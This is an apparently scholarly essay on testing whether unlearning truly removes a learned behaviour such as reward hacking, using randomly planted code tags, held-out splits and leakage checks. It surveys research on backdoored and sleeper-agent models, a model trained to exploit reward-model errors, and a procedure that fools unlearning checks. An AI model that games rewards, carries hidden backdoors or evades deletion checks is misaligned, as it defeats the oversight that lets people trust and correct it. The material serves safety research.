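Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on answers containing four-digit codes and measured each code's exposure by ranking it against all 10,000 possibilities. Exposure depended most on whether the training prompt also contained the code. When GPT-OSS-20B had to produce the code without seeing it in the prompt, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits by 16 appearances. When the prompt showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the prompt, even when the researchers substituted a new one.

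An experimenter could easily make this mistake with a planted tag. A quick way to produce tagged examples is to tell a model "add the comment shim 7Q4" and save its answers. If that instruction stays in the training prompts, the model trained on them will probably learn to follow it rather than memorize the tag. The experimenter has to remove the instruction from the prompts before training.

In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) planted 20 network identifiers in records of security scans and trained four small models on them. They measured exposure by ranking each identifier against 100 valid variants of the same form, such as other addresses in the same block. Mean exposure after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 bits, compared with about 1 bit by chance. Exposure dropped sharply when they cut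 the number of weight updates to about an eighth, so a short planting run may fail to plant the signature.

Kapelinski and Kreutz's results also support the screening step. Three of the four models memorized realistic machine names better than addresses reserved for documentation. They suggest that the models had already learned the documentation addresses in pretraining and so assigned the planted one about the same probability as its neighbours.

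*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends testing models with planted behaviours for general ability and natural output as well as for the behaviour itself, which here is the tag. If planting has damaged a model, it may respond to suppression differently from an ordinary one.

### Private backdoors as a check on deletion

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) applied random planting to a question closer to that of a recovery test. Users have given data to a company that trains a model on it, and they want to check that the company honours a request to delete the data. Before handing the data over, each user secretly adds a random trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, to some examples and relabels them with a randomly chosen answer. A model trained on these examples gives that answer whenever an input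 contains the trigger. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model inputs with the trigger and counts how often it gives the chosen answer.

The null hypothesis is that the company deleted the data, and the test can go wrong in two ways:

- A type I error rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. The user accuses an honest company.
- A type II error accepts the null hypothesis when it is false. The user misses data that the company kept.

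With 5% of users taking part, half of their data modified and 30 test queries, the type I and type II error rates were both below 1 in 1,000. The users also needed a prior rate, which they could get by trying a trigger that nobody had trained into the model. In a recovery test, a type I error means claiming that the tag survived when it was gone, and a type II error means missing a trace that was there.

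The low error rates apply to image and text classifiers and to a company that either retrains without the data or doesn't. A company that deliberately cheats may still pass the check. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that passes backdoor checks while preserving what the model learned from the deleted data. It retrains without the deleted examples but replaces them with remaining ones that move the weights in a similar direction.

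In a recovery test, a signature can disappear while the behaviour it was supposed to track remains, even if everyone involved is honest. Some suppression methods train directly against the examples that taught the behaviour, and those examples contain the tag. Such a method might learn to block the string "7Q4" and leave the equality trick largely intact. The people who carry out the suppression should therefore not know the tag, and the suppression data should not contain it unless the method under test requires the original examples.

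### The Random Birthdays experiment

The best evidence on how random planted details respond to suppression and relearning concerns facts. Deeb and Roger generated random names and random years of birth, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965". No model could know these beforehand, so they first fine-tuned a model on them and then tried to make it unlearn them in three ways:

- Gradient Difference pushes the model away from the facts to be forgotten while training it normally on other material.
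- Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on wrong years.
- RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the network's internal activity when it processes the facts to be forgotten.

They then retrained the model on four fifths of the birthdays (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. Each question offered four years to choose from. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

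In the first version of the experiment, retraining brought the forgotten birthdays back. Then a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35% for Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer, but it stayed high for RMU. They don't explain why a few duplicates changed the results so much. Anyone who builds a pool at random should have a program check it for repeats.

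Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. If that figure comes from one set of 157 questions, the model answered 49 correctly, about 10 more than expected from guessing, which is not surprising for the best of several training runs. So the birthdays in the retraining set revealed little or nothing about the others.

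This control also changes how to interpret the recovery rates. Because the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, at most a few points above the untaught model's. Retraining may therefore have recovered nothing after Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer, although a rate of 35% could be misread as a third of the knowledge coming back.

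Two results count against the explanation that random facts are unrecoverable by nature. Under that explanation, retraining on some birthdays might never reach the others because a model has to memorize each one separately. But the same birthdays did come back after RMU. The second result comes from a test in which Deeb and Roger knew that the information was still there. They taught the birthdays using only the lower half of the network, reaching 98% accuracy, then ran Gradient Difference on only the upper half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

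### Whether planted details are too shallow

The main objection to planted signatures is that they may be easier to erase than what a model learned in pretraining. When Deeb and Roger ran the same three methods on pretrained facts, such as the years of historical events, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy for every method. Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer thus seem to have erased the planted birthdays but only hidden the pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they recommend also testing unlearning on pretrained information.

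Planted tags may be easier to erase than the habit of cheating, just as planted birthdays may be easier to erase than pretrained facts. If so, suppression could erase the tag but leave the habit in place. The tag would then fail to return in the test, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone. But a tag that returns without leakage still shows that a trace of the original learning survived, and its return is stronger evidence if planted details are easier to erase.

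Later work on models that handle both images and text supports the same conclusion. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones taught by fine-tuning. Under identical unlearning settings, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

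Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Fine-tuned knowledge can always be removed without losing other knowledge, because the weights from before fine-tuning lack it and still contain the rest. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to return to, and under their assumptions, removing it always removes some other knowledge too. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of when the knowledge was learned, because the model had presumably also seen the real faces and landmarks more often and in more varied contexts.

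It is unclear how far these results carry over to reward hacking. A model that learned to cheat through reward did so after pretraining, so its cheating is in a sense fine-tuned too. No published experiment seems to have made the relevant comparison, between a tag planted in a short training run and a habit reinforced over thousands of reward-training steps. Some of what the model uses to cheat, such as its knowledge of particular exploits, may also come from pretraining.

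Some planted behaviours survive further training. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes several Llama models with planted backdoors. In one version of the 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor. In one version of the 8-billion-parameter model, neither this training nor training the model to talk like a pirate did so, even at unreasonably high learning rates. By contrast, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later harmless fine-tuning erased a trained behaviour and left the model's abilities intact.

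Because the results are so mixed, the experimenter should measure the tag's durability rather than assume it. One way is to copy the model before suppression and train the copy on harmless data for as many steps as suppression will take. If the copy keeps cheating but drops the tag, the tag is less durable than the behaviour, and its absence after relearning will be weak evidence about whether the behaviour survived.

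### Making a signature more durable

The most direct reply to the objection is to plant the signature earlier, during pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) trained some language models with chosen texts inserted into their pretraining data, and standard models without those texts. It then tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. None reduced the model's performance on the inserted texts to the standard model's level while preserving its performance elsewhere. Planting information therefore doesn't by itself make it easy to remove.

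Pretraining a model for one recovery test would be extremely expensive, but experiments can share a run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a single pretraining run that included many experiments, among them canaries and random watermarks. The researchers also generated 1,000 watermarks that they left out of the training data for comparison.

Planting the signature in a finished pretrained model, before instruction tuning, is a compromise that takes less compute. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did this with four behaviours, including hard-coding the expected answers to tests, a form of reward hacking. The resulting models were 30 to 46 percentage points less likely to treat made-up entities as real than models that received the same training after instruction tuning. The timing therefore affected what else the models learned, but this result doesn't show that behaviours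 planted earlier are harder to remove.

For reward hacking, the experimenter could put the tag in a few demonstrations at the start, then run a long period of reward training in which tagged exploits keep succeeding. Because the tag earns no reward of its own, it could disappear during this training, just as other formats did when the models of Zhao and colleagues converged on a single one. The experimenter has to check again at the end that the tag is still there.

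Another reply is to tie the signature to how the exploit works. A comment does nothing, so a model can drop it and cheat just as well. The equality trick can be coded in many ways that all succeed. For example, the class may or may not have an initializer or define "not equal", and the comparison may return true directly or through a variable. Six such yes-or-no choices give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 variants. During the original training, the flawed check could reward only the randomly chosen variant, so the model would have to use it to cheat successfully. During relearning and testing, all 64 variants would have to work equally well. Otherwise the model would learn the right one from the reward, as with the bypass phrase in EleutherAI's coding problems.

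This design has two drawbacks. The base model will have much stronger preferences among ways of writing a class than among meaningless tags. The random draw still protects against a false positive, but a weak trace may not overcome those preferences. Relearning examples also have to use some variant, while they could omit a comment. If they used every variant except the drawn one, the missing variant would reveal the draw. The experimenter can avoid this by reserving a few variants for relearning before drawing from the rest. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of such a signature.

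An experimenter can also plant several signatures at different depths, each chosen by a separate random draw. One might be a comment planted just before suppression, another a class name that the model has used throughout reward training, and a third a variant of the mechanism. If only the comment fails to return, this is more likely because it was shallow than because the behaviour was completely removed.

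But the signatures will affect one another. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes appearing four times in GPT-OSS-20B's training had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every code appeared equally often. When they trained some codes more heavily, the median for the codes with four appearances rose to the maximum. Timing also matters. In a smaller model, moving eight appearances of a code from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. A signature planted early may therefore be weak before suppression begins. The experimenter should measure every signature at that point to avoid mistaking a weak start for successful removal. They can also train more models with different signatures to check that the result doesn't depend on one set of draws.

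Natural habits are still worth testing alongside the planted ones. Their prior rates are harder to establish, but they developed together with the cheating. If the tag does not return but several natural habits chosen in advance reappear at far higher rates than in the never-trained model, the tag was probably too shallow, and its absence is no reason to think that suppression erased the behaviour.

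## Dividing the details into those taught again and those tested

An experimenter who has planted only one tag has to keep it out of the relearning data, and the untagged examples may teach the model to omit it. With many planted details, the experimenter can reteach some and test the others. If suppression hid them all in the same way, relearning some should uncover the rest.

### Retraining on T

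Deeb and Roger developed this design for facts and call it retraining on T. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Split them at random into two sets. T is the relearning set and V is the held-out set.
3. Suppress the facts in both sets, treating them alike.
4. Retrain the suppressed model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Suppression has to cover V as well as T, since otherwise there would be nothing to recover. Write *U*<sub>T∪V</sub>(θ) for the weights after suppressing both sets, and Attack<sub>T</sub> for any procedure that tries to recover V from those weights and the facts in T. The suppression method is as weak as the best attack on it:

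max<sub>Attack</sub> *E*[Accuracy<sub>V</sub>(Attack<sub>T</sub>(*U*<sub>T∪V</sub>(θ)))],

where *E* is the average over random splits into T and V. Retraining is only one possible attack, so the accuracy it reaches is a lower bound on this maximum.

Retraining on T must not teach V to a model that knows neither set. For example, WMDP, a collection of questions about hazardous knowledge, contains two nearly identical questions about the purpose of one program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining would teach any model the answer, and its correct answer on V would look like recovered memory.

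Deeb and Roger checked the condition directly only for their random birthdays. They could not do the same for facts from pretraining, because there is no version of their main model, Llama 3 8B, that never read about the twentieth century. For those facts they relied on choosing questions that share little information:

- Years asks when major events of the twentieth century happened. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man.
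- MMLU is a standard set of exam questions. They grouped its subjects into ten broad categories, with four for T, one for V and five to check that the model kept its other knowledge.
- WMDP-Deduped is a cleaned version of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They removed questions that tested a skill through a repeated template, then removed any question whose wording or answer was too similar to another's. This cut about 3,260 questions to 785, and most of the discarded ones were probably harmless.

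Each dataset had five splits of 157 questions, four for retraining (T) and one for testing (V). Deeb and Roger suppressed the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so retraining did not simply reverse the suppression on the same text.

The recovery rate for pretrained facts was at least 88% on all three datasets, as long as suppression reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger suppression did not help much. In one series on Years, RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Even then, retraining recovered most of the dates, so RMU had not removed them.

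Without a never-trained model for comparison, the evidence leaves open that retraining on multiple-choice questions might improve how a model answers such questions in general, which would raise accuracy on V without uncovering any hidden knowledge. But that could hardly explain the accuracy on dates. A model that had lost the dates would have to guess among four years, and practice with the format cannot make it guess better than 25% unless the questions give the answers away.

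Searching for the best result also biases the test towards finding recovery. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy on V after each of six passes through T, and reported the highest figure, averaged over two choices of V. This is reasonable for an attack, because a real attacker would search too. In a recovery test, the experimenter has to give the never-trained model the same search, or the suppressed model will have more chances to score well by luck.

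### How much to teach again

A larger relearning set makes a stronger attempt to undo the suppression but leaves fewer details to test. Deeb and Roger calculate that with their two runs of 157 questions, the uncertainty in accuracy is at most 5.5 percentage points either way. *RepSelect* (2026), a later study of unlearning, adopted their approach but split its questions in half, leaving 95 biology questions for testing. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a single run on 95 questions has an uncertainty of up to 10 points.

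A very small relearning set can sometimes recover suppressed knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppression with RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 29.9%. Training on five examples from outside the suppressed material raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so this is good evidence that the knowledge was still there. But if five examples had recovered nothing, the experimenter would not know whether the knowledge was gone or the training was too weak to restore it.

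Accuracy before retraining also matters when comparing suppression methods, because a model that still answers 40% of V has less to regain than one that answers 25%. To account for this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves each model after every pass of suppression, retrains every saved copy on T, and compares copies that had almost the same accuracy before retraining.

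### When learning T teaches V

Invented facts can fail this condition too. In an experiment with fictitious authors, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy rose on questions it had never seen.

One explanation is that *TOFU* (2024), the source of the biographies, used GPT-4 to write them from a template. The template specified a name based on the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, and the book titles drew on keywords from real books in the author's genre. A model that learns these patterns can often pick the most likely option. If a question mentions that an author writes crime novels and only one of four titles sounds like a crime novel, the model can choose it without having heard of the author. The problem was worse in an early version of the dataset, where GPT-4 overused words such as "tides" and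 "shadows".

The wrong options can also reveal the answer. If a language model writes them, they may be shorter or vaguer than the right one, and a few hundred questions are enough for the model being tested to learn the difference. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) looked for such cues in standard benchmarks by training simple classifiers to predict the answers from single words and pairs of adjacent words. An experimenter can train the same kind of classifier on T and test it on V. If it beats guessing, it has found a pattern that a language model could use too, but a failure to beat guessing doesn't rule out subtler patterns.

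The leakage may also have arisen because questions about the same author fell on both sides of the split. Feng and colleagues describe each question as being about a different person, but their collection has ten questions about each of 200 authors, and they don't say that they kept each author's questions on the same side. If they divided the questions at random, about 37% of the held-out questions would share an author with at least one training question in the smallest run, and about 93% in the largest. Training on one question about an author often helps with others, since a question about the author's prizes may mention their genre. The experiment therefore shows that information leaked across this split, but not how much would have leaked if the two sides had no authors in common.

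### Why exploits are harder to separate

Researchers can make facts independent by drawing them at random, but they usually can't do the same for exploits, because many ways of cheating depend on the same skill of noticing what a checker doesn't check.

EleutherAI's first study of reward hacking shows the size of the problem. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were fine-tuned on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, the models found about 35% of those in the new types. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in under 5%.

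Nobody had trained the 13 test exploits into these models and then suppressed them. So if a suppressed GPT-OSS model, after relearning, used an exploit type on 25% of tasks without having been retaught it, that rate would be no higher than that of a model with no suppressed exploits to recover. The same rate in a Qwen model would be more surprising.

The exploits carried over partly because the hints in the problem descriptions, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages, supplied part of the answer, and partly because fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions, such as an exploit that replaces working functions with mock versions, which both models managed only after fine-tuning. An exploit type can therefore have a measured rate of zero before relearning and still appear afterwards in a model that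 never learned it.

Some apparent exploits were accidental, as in EleutherAI's later study. One of the flawed checkers has too few tests, and the smallest Qwen model scored well on it because its genuine attempts at a solution often mishandled unusual inputs.

If an exploit type returns without being taught again, that is therefore weak evidence that it survived. Even if the model uses it far more often than the never-trained model does, the difference may reflect only a general disposition to cheat.

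### Keeping a detail out of every other stage

A detail can be absent from the relearning examples and still reach the model through another stage of training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example involving a form of reward hacking. Developers often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human ratings. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five, including a preference for poems followed by extra rhyming lines about the poem itself.

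The finished model exploited the five held-out errors in 45% of the answers where it could, compared with 17% for the original model. Before the demonstrations, it had trained on 522,670 invented documents that described all 52 errors, including those five, so the increase doesn't show that it inferred them from the demonstrations alone.

The documents alone changed the model's behaviour very little. After reading them, it exploited the held-out errors 20% of the time. Demonstrations of the other 47 errors raised this to 34%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45%. When Marks and colleagues repeated the process without the documents, the rate rose only from 17% to 20%. For two other choices of five held-out errors, the model's use of them rose when the process included the documents and fell when it didn't.

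The researchers had used another model to discard every demonstration in which a held-out error could have applied, but a manual check found that it had missed a few, which made the comparison without documents necessary. The documents might have made it easier to learn from those few, so comparing the two models could not fully rule out leakage from the demonstrations. The researchers therefore trained another version of the model with reinforcement learning and no demonstrations, and its use of the held-out errors still increased. However, this stage had no filter, so an answer that exploited a held-out error could earn reward if it also exploited one of the 47, and the reward would then reinforce both.

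In a recovery test, the held-out details should appear only in the original training that taught the behaviour. It is easy to overlook that they can also leak in during suppression. Suppose the experimenter suppresses the equality trick partly by training on a policy document that describes each forbidden exploit and quotes the tags found in past examples. This exposes the model to the held-out tags again, and although the document lists them as things to avoid, the model might reproduce them after relearning. Giving the same suppression to a model that never had the original training would reveal the leak, but the experimenter could no longer measure what had survived from that training.

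How far training spreads to held-out behaviour also depends on the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents with Llama 3.3 70B. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the model exploit the held-out errors, but fine-tuning on high-scoring answers did not. In the original experiment, fine-tuning on demonstrations had raised the held-out rate by 14 points. The two studies used different models and data, so it isn't clear why they disagree. An experimenter who uses one method for relearning can't take the never-trained rate from a test that used another.

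### Choosing what to split

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as one unit when dividing the details. The table lists four options and, for each, what a model with no memory could use to get held-out details right.

| Unit | Taught again | Tested | What could help a model with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Some questions about a person or event | Other questions about the same one | Facts that imply one another, repeated wording |
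| Topic | Questions about some events | Questions about other events | General knowledge, cues in how the questions are written |
| Exploit type | Some ways of cheating | Other ways of cheating | Skill at finding flaws, hints in the task |
| Random pairing | The tags that belong to some kinds of task | The tags that belong to other kinds | Almost nothing, if each tag has its own random draw |

Splitting by topic removes much of the leakage that splitting by item allows. But it may make recovery harder, because relearning one event might not undo the suppression of another. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested a new suppression method on 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They then retrained the model on the questions about two subjects and tested it on the 60 about the other three.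 It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000.

Before suppression, the model knew 76% of all 100 answers, which would be about 46 out of 60. Relearning therefore recovered at most about a fifth of that knowledge. The answers were specific names, dates and places that a model would rarely guess, but Singh and colleagues counted a question as known if the model answered any of many rewordings correctly, which makes a lucky guess more likely to count. They tested only one such split and did not test a model that had never been trained on these details, so some of the nine correct answers may not be memories.

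The figure may be low because the method removed most of the facts, or because relearning two subjects was a poor way to reach the other three. Deeb and Roger's results on MMLU count against the second explanation as a general rule, because retraining on four categories of exam questions recovered a fifth. Singh and colleagues also found that questions on related historical subjects could bring back the suppressed facts after other methods. After gradient difference, for example, accuracy rose from 2% to 53%. Facts of this kind can therefore return, so the new method probably removed many of them or hid them more deeply. Retraining the other models on the same two subjects would have been a more direct check.

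Another test split the Salem questions by item. Retraining on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions recovered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10, respectively. These samples are too small to compare with the topic split, because one correct answer in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

### Random pairings

For a planted signature, the safest unit to divide is a random pairing between a context and a tag. The experimenter chooses 40 kinds of programming task, such as sorting lists or reading dates, and draws a tag for each from the pool of 64, instead of using one tag for every use of the equality trick. During the original training, the model learns to use the trick with the tag assigned to that kind of task. The experimenter suppresses this behavior, then retrains the model on the tagged exploits for 20 kinds of task and tests it on the other 20.

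After relearning, a never-trained model will write tags too, because its examples all had one. But those examples don't show which tag belongs to a kind of task they leave out. The tag the model writes most often for each of the 20 held-out kinds has a 1 in 64 chance of being right, so on average it will get 0.3 of them right. It would get three or more right only about 0.4% of the time. The experimenter can therefore count how often the suppressed model writes the right tag and ignore how often it writes any tag at all.

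The tag for each kind of task has to be drawn separately from the whole pool. If every kind had a different tag, the 20 tags in the relearning set could be ruled out for the held-out kinds. That would leave 44 possibilities and raise the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 64 to 1 in 44. In a pool of 40 tags, the chance would double from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20. With separate draws, some kinds of task will share a tag, which is harmless, but no kind of task should appear twice with different tags.

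Pairings also make relearning by reward safer, because the experimenter can restrict the reward training to the 20 kinds of task in the relearning set. The model then can never earn reward for a held-out tag in its proper context. Marks and colleagues could not guarantee this, because ordinary chat prompts let their model exploit trained and held-out errors in the same answer.

The drawback is that the model has to memorize 40 details instead of one. Before suppression, the experimenter should check each kind of task separately, because a model that writes the same tag everywhere has learned to tag its exploits but not which tag goes with which kind of task.

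The context can also be the exploit type itself. Suppose each of EleutherAI's 26 types had its own random tag during the original training, and the experimenter then retrained the model on 13 of them with their tags. If the other 13 exploits returned, that would still be weak evidence, since models can find them unaided. But if they returned with the right tags, skill at finding flaws could not explain why the tags matched.

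## Checking the relearning data and procedure for leaks

Nobody can infer a randomly drawn tag from the tags on other tasks, but the experimenter can still leak it by accident. A search for leaks has to cover every way the tag could reach the model or affect the reported score after suppression, including the relearning examples, the test prompts and the choice of which run to report.

Deeb and Roger's thought experiment, in which the World Health Organization was founded a year later, suggests a general check: whether anything in the relearning data would have changed if the draw had picked a different held-out tag. When a program builds the data, the experimenter can run it once with the real tag and once with a substitute, then compare the files. If they are identical, the data can't reveal the tag. This comparison doesn't work for data that the original cheating model wrote, because a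 different draw would have produced a different model.

The table lists six routes by which a detail can leak, with an example from the coding model and a check for each.

| Route | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The tag is still in a file name that the training prompt includes | Search everything the model reads, ignoring case and punctuation |
| Paraphrase | A comment mentions "the seven-Q-four shim" | Compare texts by meaning, and have a language model flag suspicious examples |
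| Inference from several examples | The tags follow the alphabetical order of the tasks | Give the relearning set to a never-trained model and test it on the held-out tags |
| Hint in a test prompt | The prompt ends with "shim 7" | Give the never-trained model the same prompts |
| Data from the old model | The cheating model writes the relearning examples | Use a writer that never had access to the tag |
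| Choice based on held-out results | The experimenter reports the run in which most tags returned | Choose the settings on a third split |

### Copies and paraphrases

The most obvious leak is relearning data that contains the answer to a test question. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) cites an earlier study that retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it who Harry's friends were. The answer is in those books, so a correct reply is not evidence that the model retained it through unlearning.

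To find copies of a tag, the experimenter should search for all 64 candidates, not just the drawn one. Short strings occur by chance, for example inside long identification codes, and the counts for the other 63 show roughly how often. Any clean-up should also remove all 64. If the experimenter deletes only "7Q4", it may become the only candidate missing from the data, which would reveal that it was the one drawn.

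Partial copies also leak information. If a relearning example still contains "7Q" and only two candidates start that way, the chance of guessing the tag rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2. In one test, Hu and colleagues deleted the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" from the relearning text but left the surnames, and the relearned model produced both full names. Any model that has learned about the books could produce "Hermione" from "Granger", so this result is much weaker evidence than if the model had recovered a name that the text omitted entirely.

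A string search misses paraphrases. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates from their questions on hazardous knowledge by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They treated two questions as too similar if their similarity score was above 0.6 for biology or 0.7 for cybersecurity, and read pairs just below those limits to check that the questions concerned different facts. This check is more useful for natural habits than for tags. It might catch a comment about "an object that is always equal", which hints at the class name, but an arbitrary string like "7Q4" has little meaning to compare.

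A language model can also check for leaks. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write background articles for relearning and told it not to include the answers to the test questions. They then had it check each article and rewrite it without anything that gave an answer away. The weakness is that GPT-4 could probably answer many of the questions, and it wrote the replacements itself. Deleting the whole example is safer than having a model that can answer the questions revise it.

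Replacing the words that give away an answer can also fail. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, the researchers edited a passage about an enzyme, replacing the answers to their test questions with unrelated words. One question asked where a certain form of the enzyme occurs. The original passage said it occurs only in male germinal cells, and the altered passage said "exclusively in male basalt cells", which still contains half the answer.

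### Recovery from related text

Relearning can bring back a keyword that none of the relearning examples contain. Hu and colleagues trained the small model Phi-1.5 on TOFU's biographies of fictitious authors, suppressed what it had learned about ten of the authors, and retrained it on text that mentioned only one book by each. They then prompted it for the authors' other books. Given a prompt that listed "Promise by the Seine" as one author's book, the model added "Le Petit Sultan", as it had before suppression. It succeeded 40% of the time after 30 relearning steps but only 20% after 60, when it had started to generate false titles that resembled the one in the prompt.

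The researchers trained the original Phi-1.5 on the relearning text alone to see whether the model could have guessed the titles from that text. It never produced a missing title. However, this comparison model had not been trained on TOFU's other 190 authors, and that training could have taught the suppressed model what the dataset's titles sound like. This is unlikely to explain an exact match such as "Le Petit Sultan", but it might explain near misses such as "The Whispering Heart" for "The Whisper of Hearts". The researchers did not count near misses as successes.

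"Hermione Granger" is far easier to guess. In another test, the researchers removed every sentence containing either of her names from a Harry Potter book, retrained a suppressed Llama-2 model on the rest, and asked questions such as which student owns a Time-Turner. The model named her again, which is good evidence that suppression had only hidden the name. But Llama-2 had very likely learned about her in pretraining, and the researchers report no results on this test for a model without their added training, so the name may have come from pretraining instead.

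Their experiment on lists of first names is closer to a planted tag. A Llama-2 model memorized lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark". The researchers suppressed the lists, then retrained the model on the same lists cut off right after "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original training, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 test prompts after 17 steps of relearning. When it had occurred only once, "Mark" never came back. A base model trained on the cut-off lists didn't produce the pair, so the cut-off lists had not supplied it.

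A tag could return in the same way. If the original training strongly linked "shim" to "7Q4", relearning examples with the bare comment "shim" might restore "7Q4". The word is safe to include because it precedes all 64 candidates and so doesn't reveal which one was trained.

### Why sentence form matters

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* examined which property of related text causes relearning. It also used ten TOFU authors, but tested whether a suppressed model could give an author's full name when told the author's birthplace and date of birth. It compared two relearning sets, one with other questions about the same ten authors and one with questions about the full names of different authors.

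To measure how alike two texts are in form, they counted the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer text).

The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the test questions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The set about the same authors averaged 0.2349. In one comparison, relearning on other authors' names restored 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47, while relearning on the same authors restored none at any of these points.

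The researchers also ran both kinds of relearning on a model that had never trained on the ten authors, and it scored zero throughout. This model is a better comparison than the original Phi-1.5, used in the experiment on book titles, because it had trained on the other 190 authors and could also have learned how TOFU names its characters. If there was one question per author, a score of zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, still far below 80%.

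The relearning set about the same authors overlapped with the test more than the researchers suggest. In one of its examples, the question is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. The matching test question is the name of an author born in Kuwait City, so the relearning set contained the answer, but with question and answer reversed. Yet neither the suppressed model nor the never-trained one learned to give the name. Finding a test answer in the relearning data is therefore a reason to check for a leak, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from that data.

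An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded the opposite, that recovery depends mainly on topic. It compared training on closely related text, loosely related text and "Lorem ipsum" filler, with one pass through each set. The sets differed in size, so a model trained on a larger set also received more weight updates. When the researchers gave every set the same number of updates, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even training on the filler restored about as much as training on passages about Harry.

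Filler can't contain the answers, but its effect may still not be evidence of survival. The measure was word overlap with the original model's answers, and a model that suppression has made incoherent could gain some overlap just by writing normal sentences again. Filler also doesn't always restore performance. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues found that training on gibberish raised a suppressed model's accuracy only from 24.67% to 25.05%, while training on relevant text raised it to 47.79%. The two experiments used different tasks and training budgets, so the difference in results may not be due to the filler.

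Form has this effect because many unlearning methods lower the probability of every word in the sentences to be forgotten. In TOFU, the answers share a frame, such as "The full name of the author … is", and only the last few words differ. Every example lowers the probability of the frame, so the model loses it more thoroughly than any particular name. The model then can't answer because it no longer starts the sentence that leads to the name.

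The researchers tested this by writing the frame themselves and letting the suppressed model continue. The model gave the correct name in about 90% of cases. Relearning on other authors' names has a similar effect because it teaches the model to write the frame again. When the researchers instead suppressed the same facts using questions with varied wording, supplying the frame recovered 30% of the names early in suppression and none later.

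In a recovery test, the relearning examples should look as much as possible like the original cheating. If the original model wrote "shim 7Q4" above its class, the examples for other kinds of task should have their own tags in the same place and format. If the examples have a different form and no tag returns, a better cue might have brought one back.

### Prompts and the injection budget

A test prompt can leak in the same ways as a training example, such as through a file name or an error message. Prompts optimized by a computer are harder to judge. Some researchers attack suppressed models by searching automatically for a string of tokens that makes a model answer forgotten questions when the string is placed before each question. The string usually looks like nonsense, so nobody can tell by reading it whether it contains answers.

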